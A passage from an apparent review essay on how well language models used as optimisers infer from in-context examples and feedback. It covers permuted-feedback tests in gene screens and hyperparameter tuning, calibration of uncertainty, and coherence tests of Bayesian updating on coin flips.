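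A GP makes the same prediction whatever order the trials come in, but GPT-3.5's predictions in LLAMBO changed with the order. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained were also sensitive to order. So the theory makes Bayesian behaviour plausible, but only measurements on real models can show how closely they approach it.

### Learning functions that nobody has published

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, made such measurements with functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes. Some came from the squared exponential kernel, which gives smooth curves, and others from the Matérn ½ kernel, which gives jagged ones. The prompt contained up to 49 noisy input-output pairs, labelled only X and Y, and the model predicted the output for a new input. The model could not rely on recall, because the functions were new, or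 on subject knowledge, because the labels had no meaning.

The researchers compared the models' errors with two references. The error of a GP fitted to the same data gave a practical lower limit. The expected error of copying the output of the nearest known input gave an upper limit for a model that only repeats values from the prompt.

The main tests used three open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Their error generally approached that of the Gaussian process as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below the error from copying the value of the nearest example. The two larger models did better than the smallest, with no measurable difference between the two.

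The comparison with the GP is more informative than the comparison with copying the nearest value. The variances that Akata and colleagues give make the noise as large as the variation in the functions themselves, so copying the nearest value does no better on average than always answering with the function's mean, even if the nearest point has exactly the same input. The GP is also only an approximate reference. With a few examples of quickly varying functions, the models' errors were lower than the GP's, which could not happen on average if the GP had exactly the right prior. A point prediction close to the GP's does not show that the model would also state the right uncertainty.

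Other families did worse. Gemma 3 models did fairly well, but the Mistral models did very poorly. Of the Llama models, only Llama 3.1 70B sometimes beat copying the nearest value. Rychert and colleagues used that model to rerun LLAMBO, and its weakness at fitting numbers may be one reason LLAMBO's surrogate did worse in their study than in the original. Only some models infer well from examples, so a new model cannot be assumed to do so.

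Akata and colleagues then estimated the models' bias by calculating how probable their predictions were under GPs with different kernels. For functions of one input, the jagged kernel fitted best and the smooth one worst. This is weaker evidence of a preference for jagged functions than it looks, because a GP with a jagged kernel has wider uncertainty and so assigns more probability to predictions far from its mean. Even predictions from a GP with the smooth kernel fitted the jagged kernel best in the same analysis. After the researchers corrected for this effect, the models' predictions often fitted smoother kernels better. For functions of three or four inputs, the smooth kernel fitted best even without the correction.

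A preference for short length scales remained after the correction. A model with this bias treats a result as informative only about nearby settings. If a network's error changes slowly with the learning rate, the model will learn less from each trial than it could.

Further training can change the bias. Akata and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for the 8- and 14-billion-weight models on smooth functions, without changing the original weights. They used either supervised training, which teaches the correct output, or reinforcement learning, which rewards predictions for being close to it. Both methods brought errors on new functions nearer to the GP's and made the predictions more probable under smooth kernels. On functions from the jagged kernel, supervised training sometimes worsened the fit of the predictions, while reinforcement learning improved the fit for both kinds of function.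 A laboratory with many past experiments of one type could use this training to give a model a more suitable prior, but it would need an open-weight model and the computing power to train it.

### Which explanation fits which task

For every task except predicting unnamed functions, the evidence favours names, either alone or together with recall or examples.

| Task | Explanation the evidence favours | Main evidence | What remains open |
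|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot trees | Names | Some trees beat data-driven ones on two private medical tables | Whether recall raised the scores on public tables |
| Starting points for a search | Names | LLAMBO's points beat random ones even without dataset details | Whether data cards let a model recognise public datasets |
| Predicting scores and proposing settings from past trials | Names, combined with examples | Masking made LLAMBO's predictions and proposals worse | How much each contributes |
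| Classifying rows of famous tables | Names, with some recall | Accuracy fell by 6 points when Bordt and colleagues altered memorised tables | How much recall remains after the alterations |
| Predicting unnamed functions | Inference from examples | Qwen-3 came close to a GP | Why Llama and Mistral models did so much worse |

For optimisation, the hardest question to settle is how names and examples work together. In Xie and colleagues' account, a meaningful name raises the prior weight of the right concept, so the model needs fewer examples to identify it. If LLAMBO works this way, the performance gap between masked and unmasked prompts should shrink as trials accumulate. If the gap is the same after thirty trials, the model is probably relying on the names and making little use of the results. Running searches with and without names, on public and private datasets and at several lengths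 of history, could test this. Shuffling the results among the trials is a more direct check, because it keeps the names and removes only the information in the results.

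## Testing whether the model uses the results it is shown

In a permuted-feedback test, the researcher shuffles the scores among the past experiments shown to the model. If the model's later choices and final success stay the same, it was not learning from the results.

Suppose three trials of a random forest gave errors of 0.30 at a depth of 3, 0.20 at a depth of 6 and 0.10 at a depth of 9. An optimiser that learns from these results should next try a depth of about 9 or more. Shuffling the errors might pair 0.10 with a depth of 3, 0.30 with 6 and 0.20 with 9, and the same optimiser should then try shallow trees. A model that relies only on a prior favouring a depth of 10 will propose 10 both times.

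The prompt with shuffled scores has the same length, tested settings and best score as the prompt with the real scores. This matters because a model can benefit from a history without learning which experiments worked. For example, a list of tested genes may lead it to suggest related genes. Some researchers withhold the scores instead of shuffling them, which avoids giving the model false information.

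In an outcome test, researchers run whole searches with true and with shuffled results and compare what each finds. Running real experiments with false feedback would waste laboratory materials, so this test needs a dataset that already contains the result of every experiment the model could propose. In a choice test, they take one point in a finished search, shuffle the scores in the prompt and compare the model's next proposal with the original one. An optimiser can pass the choice test and fail the outcome test if its choices change without getting better.

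### Gene screens with shuffled results

In a gene-perturbation screen, biologists switch off one gene at a time in human cells and measure the effect. Genes with a strong effect count as hits. Humans have more than 18,000 candidate genes, so a search that finds many hits in a few hundred tests saves a lot of work. Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BioDiscoveryAgent*, had a language model choose a batch of genes, receive the results and choose the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their agent did 21% better than Bayesian optimisation methods on average over six datasets.

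Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the results shown to the agent contributed to this success. They ran the agent without its external search tools on five published screens, for five rounds of 128 genes. In the control runs, they shuffled both the measured values and the hit-or-miss labels. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs, alongside results for two standard methods and random selection. IL2 and IFNG are screens for two immune signals, and the other screens are named after the researchers who ran them.

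| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42 | 33.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true results | 39.4 | 44 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled results | 37 | 51 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45 |
| Qwen 2 7B, true results | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26 |
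| Qwen 2 7B, shuffled results | 29 | 32.4 | 29 | 24.2 | 35.4 |
| Linear UCB, Llama embeddings | 35 | 72 | 38 | 39 | 42 |
| Linear UCB, Qwen embeddings | 93 | 74 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 147.8 | 23 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 30 |
| Random selection | 23.8 | 26 | 35 | 32.2 | 34.6 |

The models found more hits with true results than with shuffled ones in only 6 of the 15 comparisons. Averaged over the five screens, all three models did slightly better with shuffled results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models choose genes from prior knowledge and ignore the feedback.

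This is good evidence against a large benefit, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Gupta and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. Qwen found 9.4 more hits on Sanchez Down with shuffled results than with true ones, and Llama found 7.6 more on Sanchez. Shuffled results should not help, so these gaps are presumably noise, and noise that large could hide a real gain of several hits. The Qwen rows are also weak evidence about feedback because the agent clearly beat random selection only on IL2. A model that knows little about which genes matter probably also knows little about what a hit implies for other genes.

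The table only partly supports Gupta and colleagues' further claim that classical methods consistently outperformed the agents. Linear UCB (upper confidence bound) fits a linear model to the results and picks genes with a high prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty. It and the GP both represent each gene by an embedding, a list of numbers taken here from inside the language model. Linear UCB beat the Qwen agent on all five screens but the Llama agent on only three. The GP found far more hits than any other method on IL2 but fewer than random selection on the other four screens, so a biologist starting a new screen would not know which of the two classical methods to pick. On Sanchez Down, the Llama agent beat both.

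The GP's figures are also identical, to the decimal, for the two sets of embeddings. Different inputs would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so Gupta and colleagues may have run the GP only once.

A second comparison in the same paper supports linear UCB more strongly. Apparently using gene embeddings designed for biology, linear UCB found 110, 98, 51, 75 and 87 hits on the five screens. On every screen, this was more than any version of the agent found, including versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 4 Sonnet and a gene-search tool. The GP still did worse than random selection on four of the five screens. With a good representation of the genes, linear UCB therefore beat the agents consistently, but the GP did not.

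### A newer model that does learn

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and more runs. The data come from Cell Painting, in which biologists stain six parts of a cell and measure thousands of features in the microscope images. The dataset records the effect of switching off each of about 8,000 genes. In each search, the model looked for genes that change one feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus in one stain. Only 1% to 2% of the genes did. A search had ten rounds of 100 genes, and the researchers ran ten searches for each of ten features under each condition.

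They shuffled the hit labels within each batch, so the model was still shown the right number of hits per round. The table gives the average number of hits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 over all ten features, for the feature where true results helped most, and for the one where they helped least.

| Method | All ten features | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
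| Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 | 43.1 | 14.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true results and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| Random selection | 11.0 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

The model did better with true results than with shuffled ones on all ten features. On the three hardest features, it found between a quarter and two fifths fewer hits with shuffled results than with no results. A model that ignored the labels could not lose hits this way. Wainrib and colleagues report that the model pursued unproductive gene families after false hits.

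The same habit helped when the results were true. When one member of a protein complex was a hit, the model proposed the untested members next. This works because the proteins in a complex do a job together, so switching off any of them tends to have a similar effect. It also explains why the gain varied so much between features, as the gain was largest where the hits came in related groups.

In the version with a list of hypotheses, the model also received the ten features that each tested gene changed most. It listed possible mechanisms with a confidence level for each, and revised the list after every round. This resembles explicit Bayesian updating, but it added only 2.1 hits.

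The older Sonnet 4.5 found 20.1 hits without results and 21.8 with the same feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 45% of the genes it proposed with feedback were real genes missing from the dataset, which the program replaced with random ones. For Sonnet 4.6 this share was 9%. With so many of its choices replaced, anything Sonnet 4.5 learned from the results had little chance of raising its hit count. Wainrib and colleagues point out, however, that the two models differ in many other ways, so better instruction-following may not fully explain the difference in their results.

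Ordinary code also did part of the model's reasoning. It counted the most common beginnings of the hits' names, such as TAF or POLR, and added the top five to the prompt. The model was instructed to look for genes with similar names. A short program that tested more genes with the same beginnings might have achieved much of the gain, but Wainrib and colleagues did not try one. Their GP, which they call a deliberately conservative baseline, could not show this, because it measured the similarity of genes by known protein interactions rather than by name. The feedback was also free of noise, because each gene had one fixed, precomputed result.

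### A smaller gain across many screens

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 20 genome-wide screens from after 2021. Each search again had ten rounds of 100 genes. In the control runs, the models saw only the list of genes already tested, without the hit labels. The main measure, the enrichment factor, is the number of hits found divided by the number that random selection would find, with a penalty for invalid gene names.

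| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 0.33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 0.33 |

All five models used the results, but each kept around nine tenths of its score without them. The strongest and weakest models lost nearly the same amount, so the differences in total score came almost entirely from the models' prior knowledge.

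Edwards and colleagues compared the models with AssayFormer, a small network they trained on 1,349 earlier screens. It receives a description of the screen and the results so far, and ranks the untested genes. One stage of its training rewarded it only for finding more hits than a version without access to the results, so it had to learn from the results. In one screen, it found 11 hits when it chose the fourth batch with the labels from the first 300 genes, and 7 when it chose without them.

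AssayFormer gained much more from results than any language model did, but its final score was only 4.83, compared with 4.81 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest language model, which had no special training. Language models found many hits in the first rounds and then slowed down, while AssayFormer started slowly and kept improving. A search in which Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer chose the rest scored 5.67.

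Two features of the benchmark favour prior knowledge. Edwards and colleagues included only test screens on which the best language model in an earlier benchmark had done reasonably well, which excluded screens about which such models have almost no prior knowledge. The test screens were also new to AssayFormer but probably not to language models trained years later, so some of the scores obtained without labels may reflect recall of published results.

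### Whether the next choice changes

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, directly tested the choices DeepSeek V4 Pro made while tuning the training of a neural network that predicts how a physical quantity changes over time. The network already worked for one physical regime, such as a slow flow, and had to adapt to another. The tests covered two families of equations. The advection equation describes a profile that moves at a constant speed, and Burgers' equation describes one that also steepens and spreads out.

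Each proposal chose twelve settings, including the learning rate, the loss function and the rollout length (the number of steps the network predicts in a row during training). The language model received a description of the equation, the scores of past trials and details of how each training run went. The language model, random search and TPE each had 20 trials. The researchers used 12 adaptation tasks with three random seeds each, or 36 runs.

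The language model's final configuration had a lower test error than random search's in all 36 runs and than TPE's in 35. The margin was large in the hardest Burgers' task, where the median error was 0.020 for the language model, 0.052 for TPE and 0.070 for random search. It was smaller in one advection task, where the errors were 0.0122, 0.0153 and 0.0175. In a separate check on two tasks, the language model with 20 trials still beat TPE with 25 in five of six runs. TPE was still improving at the end of several runs, so it might catch up with a larger budget. It also received neither the description nor the training details, and no method started from a default configuration.

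The model had much of its advantage before it was shown any results. Its first proposal typically beat 91.7% of the 60 random configurations the researchers tried on the same task, and 34 of the 36 first proposals beat the median random configuration.

To find out whether the description influenced these first proposals, Chan and Mora Jimenez kept the task the same and gave the model a description of advection, a description of Burgers' equation or no description. They collected 90 first proposals for each. The median learning rate was 0.0005 with the Burgers' text and 0.001 with the advection text. With the advection text, 80% of proposals used 0.001, compared with 39% for the Burgers' text and 40% for no description. So only the advection text changed the learning rate relative to no description. The effect on the other eleven settings was negligible. The experiment does not show that a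 higher learning rate is better for advection.

The researchers then shuffled the scores. They went back to an early, a middle and a late decision in each of 18 finished runs, rebuilt the prompt, shuffled which score belonged to which configuration and had the model propose again. They measured how far the new proposal a′ was from the original a with

d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (Σ |aⱼ − a′ⱼ| over the eight numerical settings + the number of categorical settings that differ).

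Each numerical setting runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Changing only the loss function gives a distance of 1/12, or 0.083. Moving one numerical setting by a quarter of its range gives 0.021.

A language model's answer can change when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter, or even when the prompt stays the same. The raw distance between proposals would therefore exaggerate the effect of the scores. To control for this, Chan and Mora Jimenez kept every score with its own configuration but changed the notation, writing 0.0129 as 1.29e-2. This changed more characters in the prompt than shuffling the scores did, but it moved the proposals no further than repeating the identical prompt, so the model was not merely reacting to edited text.

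Shuffling moved the next proposal by 0.085 more than the notation control did, about the size of one categorical change. The 95% interval ran from 0.073 to 0.108, and the effect was positive in all 18 runs. These runs covered six tasks. If shuffling made no difference, the chance of a positive effect in all six would be 1 in 64. Some settings were much more sensitive than others.

| Setting | Changed when the prompt was identical | Changed after shuffling |
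|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | 14.4% | 49.6% |
| Loss function | 15.9% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| Optimiser | 6.3% | 7.8% |

The researchers also moved each score together with the training details of its trial, so that the two still matched. The effect was almost as large, at 0.080.

### A changed choice can be a worse one

These experiments show that DeepSeek's proposals depend on which configuration got which score. Chan and Mora Jimenez say that this does not make the proposals rational or explain why the model beat TPE. They did not continue any search after shuffling, so they have no outcomes to compare.

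Suppose two configurations have errors of 0.0129 and 0.0131, and a second run of either could easily differ by 0.001. An optimiser that always moves towards the lower score will change its proposal when the scores are swapped, so it will pass a test that checks only for a change. But the difference is within the noise, and a learner that followed Bayes' rule would hardly change its proposal. An optimiser that moved away from good results would also pass.

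*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found this kind of overreaction. Language models failed because they reacted too strongly to weak signals, not because they clung to their priors. Prior knowledge helped them by widely varying amounts and occasionally hurt them, and no model beat the average of the statistical baselines.

An outcome test can also fail to settle the question. *FGSS-BO* (2026) adds a component to LLAMBO that tracks hypotheses and updates them from the results. On a task with retinal cells grown from stem cells, the paper shuffled the results given to this component but left those given to LLAMBO's surrogate unchanged. The final score was slightly better with true results, while early progress was faster with shuffled ones. With six runs of each, both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

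### One recommendation or six rounds of them

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, compared repeated feedback with a single piece of advice. They used 36 published protein assays, which measure how well a protein works after a change to one of its amino acids. Each search started with 96 measured variants, enough to fill one laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

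A small statistical model predicted how well each variant would work. The language model, Claude Opus 5, could edit that model's settings and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next, but it did not pick variants itself. In the full version, it received a detailed report after every round and could make new edits each time. In the single-recommendation version, it made edits only in the first round. Both versions refitted the statistical model on the new measurements, so they differed only in the language model's access to those measurements.

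The researchers scored how well the final predictions ranked unseen variants and what share of the best variants were among the top 96 predictions. On the second measure, the full version scored 0.391 and the single recommendation 0.390, compared with 0.349 for no edits and a random choice of variants. The full version ranked variants slightly worse than the single recommendation, with a difference of −0.011 on a transformed correlation scale (interval −0.028 to 0.007). Replacing the detailed report with one number also made almost no difference.

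Zeng and Luo do not claim that the two versions are equivalent, because the interval for ranking is too wide. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the result either, because when they later tried 120 configurations per assay, the one that did best in cross-validation improved ranking by 0.072 over the default settings.

The model's explanations suggest why one round was enough. In the first round, its typical explanation was that 96 measurements are few compared with the many numbers that describe each protein, and it strengthened the penalty that prevents overfitting. An experienced statistician would recommend that change before seeing any results. Later reports could refine it, but they were based on the same small set of measurements, and changing the rule for choosing variants also changed which variants the reports covered.

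The result may not hold for every use of the language model. Its edits improved ranking most, by 0.043 over no edits, when the researchers kept the choice of variants random and let the language model change only the statistical model. They did not test that design with a single recommendation, so repeated feedback may still help there.

### Why the studies disagree

Model strength accounts for part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues ran their shuffling test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models, all from 2024, while Wainrib and colleagues saw the gain from results appear between two versions of Claude given the same prompts. But Edwards and colleagues found that the 27-billion-weight Qwen model gained as much from results as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Beyond a certain level, stronger models seem to start with more knowledge but gain no more from each result. Reaching that level may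 depend partly on being able to choose from a list of allowed genes.

Prior knowledge can either reduce or increase the benefit of feedback. A model that already knows most of the likely hits has less to gain from results. In the Cell Painting data, Sonnet 4.6 found about 1.9 times as many hits as random selection without labels and 2.7 times as many with true results. In the published screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 times. However, a model also needs prior knowledge to interpret a result, since a hit is useful only if the model knows which untested genes resemble it. Redko and colleagues similarly found that when language models optimised code for particular hardware, feedback helped where the models had plenty of relevant knowledge and could destabilise the search where they had little. Feedback should therefore help most when the model knows how the candidates relate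 to one another but not which of them will work.

The effect of the number of rounds is less clear. The agents that Gupta and colleagues tested had only four chances to use results, and Wainrib and colleagues found that the advantage of feedback grew over ten rounds. But Edwards and colleagues found a modest gain in searches that also ran for ten rounds, and the protein study found none over six.

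Chan and Mora Jimenez measured choices, while the gene and protein studies measured outcomes. All of their findings would therefore fit a model that changes its choices after every result but only sometimes improves them. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same searches. If Gupta and colleagues had compared the genes Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose after seeing true results with those it chose after seeing shuffled ones, they would have shown whether it ignored the feedback or responded to it badly.

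A developer can run the choice test on any system that logs its prompts, because replaying a decision takes only a few model calls and no experiments. Repeating the unchanged prompt several times shows how much the proposals vary by chance. If shuffling the results changes the proposals no more than that, the model is probably ignoring the results, and the developer could get the same proposals without running the later experiments one at a time.

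## Testing whether its probabilities can be trusted

An optimiser that learns from its results can still choose experiments badly if its uncertainty estimates are wrong. Expected improvement depends on both the surrogate's prediction and its standard deviation, so an error in the standard deviation can change which experiment runs next even when the predictions are good.

Suppose the lowest error so far is 0.10 and the surrogate compares two candidates.

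| Candidate | Predicted error | Stated standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.10 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.005 | 2% | 0.00004 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% | 0.0045 |
| B, with its deviation understated | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.003% | 0.00000004 |

B has the worse prediction, but its expected improvement is about a hundred times A's because it has one chance in four of beating the record. If the surrogate understates B's deviation as 0.005, B's expected improvement falls to almost zero and the rule picks A. An optimiser that keeps making this mistake stays near the settings it has already tried. Overstating a deviation wastes trials too. If the surrogate gave A a deviation of 0.03, A's expected improvement would be 0.0076, and the rule would pick A over B.

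LLAMBO calculates each standard deviation from only ten answers, which adds noise. Even if the ten answers were random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the calculated value could easily be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.044. B's expected improvement would then range from 0.0009 to 0.009, a tenfold difference due to chance alone.

### Coverage, sharpness and log predictive density

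Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. Coverage of 40% for that interval means the surrogate is overconfident, and 90% means it is too cautious. Coverage alone is not enough, because a surrogate that gives every candidate the same interval can reach 68% without showing which predictions are more reliable.

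Sharpness is the average width of the intervals. Narrow intervals are better, but only if the coverage is right. Log predictive density combines the two considerations. It is the logarithm of the height of the predicted bell curve at the actual outcome y:

log p(y) = −log(σ√(2π)) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term rewards narrow intervals and the second penalises misses. If candidate B has an error of 0.121, the understated deviation scores 4.4 and the correct one 2.6. If the error is 0.09, the understated deviation scores −13.6 and the correct one 2.1. Understating the deviation therefore raises the score by 1.8 when the prediction is close and lowers it by 15.7 when it is further off.

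Liu and colleagues used all three measures on LLAMBO's surrogate. The GP had the best coverage and log predictive density, and its coverage was good even with few trials. LLAMBO came close only as the number of trials grew, even though shuffling the examples had reduced its overconfidence.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the sampling settings. GPT-3.5 ran at a temperature of 0.7 with a cut-off that removed the least likely continuations, so unusual answers were rarer than the model's own probabilities implied. But the temperature would narrow a bell curve by only about 16%, so it can't explain a large error.

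Shuffling the examples widens the intervals according to how much the prediction changes with their order. That change has no fixed relation to how far the prediction might be from the real result, so the intervals can be about right on average and still be too narrow or too wide for the candidates being compared.

A developer can measure coverage during a search by having the program record each prediction and its standard deviation before running the trial. After 20 trials, a well-calibrated surrogate should have between 10 and 17 outcomes within one standard deviation of its predictions. Eight or fewer would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The acquisition function chose these trials, so they are not a random sample, and it helps to also hide a few past results at random and have the surrogate predict them.

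### Coherence tests

Calibration tests compare a model's predictions with outcomes, while coherence tests compare the predictions with one another. Coherence tests apply whatever the model's prior is, so they can be run without knowing it.

One test of coherence is whether predictions stay the same when exchangeable data are reordered. Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian's prediction for the next flip depends on how many heads came up, not on when they did. Hyperparameter trials for a random forest are also exchangeable, because a setting would give the same result whether it was tried third or tenth. Laboratory trials may not be, for example if a reagent degrades over the weeks. GPT-3.5 fails this test in LLAMBO, where its predictions change when the program shuffles the trials.

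The other test is whether predictions drift when the model conditions on its own samples. Suppose a Bayesian considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees five heads in eight flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is now 6/10. The Bayesian then draws an invented flip from this prediction and treats it as data. A head raises the probability to 7/11, and a tail lowers it to 6/11. Heads comes up 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. An invented flip contains no information about the real coin, so it must not change the prediction on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

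*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates why this matters with the example of a headache drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50 many times over, to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as simulated patients are added to the prompt, the decision depends partly on the simulated patients instead of only on the real results.

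They tested models up to GPT-4 on data with known probabilities, and compared the samples with those of a standard Bayesian model.

| Data | Real examples in the prompt | Samples the model then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent with the Bayesian model; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | Deviations more frequent |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
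| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, which is hard to dispute if it means exact Bayesian inference. The long coin sequences are their weakest evidence because small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They make this point themselves and rely mainly on shorter sequences. LLAMBO never conditions on its own predictions, so this kind of drift would not affect it directly.

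Their third test, which is more relevant to optimisation, measures epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. An optimiser should explore where epistemic uncertainty is high, not where results vary only because of noise. For a coin, a Bayesian's epistemic uncertainty halves when the number of flips quadruples. The epistemic uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples, which is the usual situation in Bayesian optimisation. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

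*Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, still describes language models as only partly passing the coherence tests, and cites their sensitivity to the order of examples as a direct violation.

### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open-weight models. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. Example flips worked better than stating the bias, and just three brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not make them match it.

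To study the updates, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, did not fit the models' predictions. A version that discounts old flips fitted much better. At each new flip it multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a number γ and then adds the new result:

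α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails, and the probability of heads is α / (α + β).

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, the total weight of the flips cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), however long the sequence. The table gives the best-fitting γ and the corresponding limit for six of the eight models.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Most flips the estimate can be worth |
|---|---|---|
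| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta, Corona and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but the table does not support this well. A model whose estimate never carries more weight than two flips cannot become sure of a coin's bias, and an optimiser that discounted old evidence in the same way would be ignoring most of its thirty trials by the end of the search. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because the coin's bias did change and a Bayesian who expected changes would also discount old flips.

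*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on coins whose probability of heads stayed fixed. Each model received 100 flips one at a time and predicted the next flip after each. If 75 of the 100 flips are heads, the Bayesian answer is 76/102, or about 75%. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often gave predictions near 0% or 100% when the Bayesian answer was moderate. In an optimiser, this error would make a setting that usually works look certain to work.

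The models, especially the smaller ones, also made different predictions when they received the same history of flips in a single prompt rather than one flip per turn of a conversation. A developer who tests a model's calibration in one format should therefore use the same format in the search.

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether good inference leads to good predictions. They gave the models one user's film ratings, with the titles replaced by labels, and asked them to infer which of four types of user had given the ratings and to predict that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably predict the rating better.

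### Stated beliefs and actual choices

Both coin studies used models from 2024 or earlier and took the probabilities from the model's next-word predictions, with no reasoning beforehand. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, with and without reasoning. Each prompt contained a table of labelled cases with up to five yes-or-no features, and one new case. The model gave the probability of a positive outcome for the new case and, in separate requests, chose an action under nine different sets of costs.

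This design separates errors in a model's beliefs from errors in how it acts on them. Suppose the consequences of each choice make treatment worthwhile whenever the probability of illness is above 30%, and the true probability is 40%. If a model states 20% and chooses not to treat, its choice is consistent with its belief, but the belief is wrong. Sun and colleagues call the resulting loss "belief loss". If the model correctly states 40% but still chooses not to treat, they call the loss the "optimisation residual".

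When the tables had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort made no errors of either kind. So these reasoning models can do the basic calculation that the older models got wrong. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five, mainly as belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose badly even in the simplest tables. When the researchers gave it the probabilities, it still picked the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

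Some of the belief loss may not come from reasoning errors. In these tables, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, which the prompt did not mention. A model that considered which features were present would have far fewer relevant cases. For example, there are ten ways to have two features out of five, so the 50 cases with two features include only about five of each combination. The belief loss fell when Sun and colleagues scored the answers on the assumption that the particular features matter. The same ambiguity arises in optimisation, because it is not clear from a list of trials alone whether two settings interact.

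In LLAMBO, code turns the model's stated beliefs into a choice, so only errors in those beliefs can harm the search. In direct proposal, the model names the next experiment itself, so it can also choose badly given its beliefs. Training that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the other. When Sun and colleagues rewarded open models for accurate probabilities, the probabilities improved but the decisions did not always improve with them. Rewarding good decisions led to better decisions without making the stated probabilities more accurate. Good past choices are therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are right.

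### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another way to improve a model's updating is to train it on the answers of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 possible users has a fixed set of preferences, so a program can calculate the exact probability of each set after every round.

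The researchers trained three open-weight models on 10 conversations per user. In one version, the assistant in the training conversations always recommended the right flight. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the share of correct recommendations on new flights after the fifth round. Guessing at random scores 33%, and the Bayesian program scores 81%.

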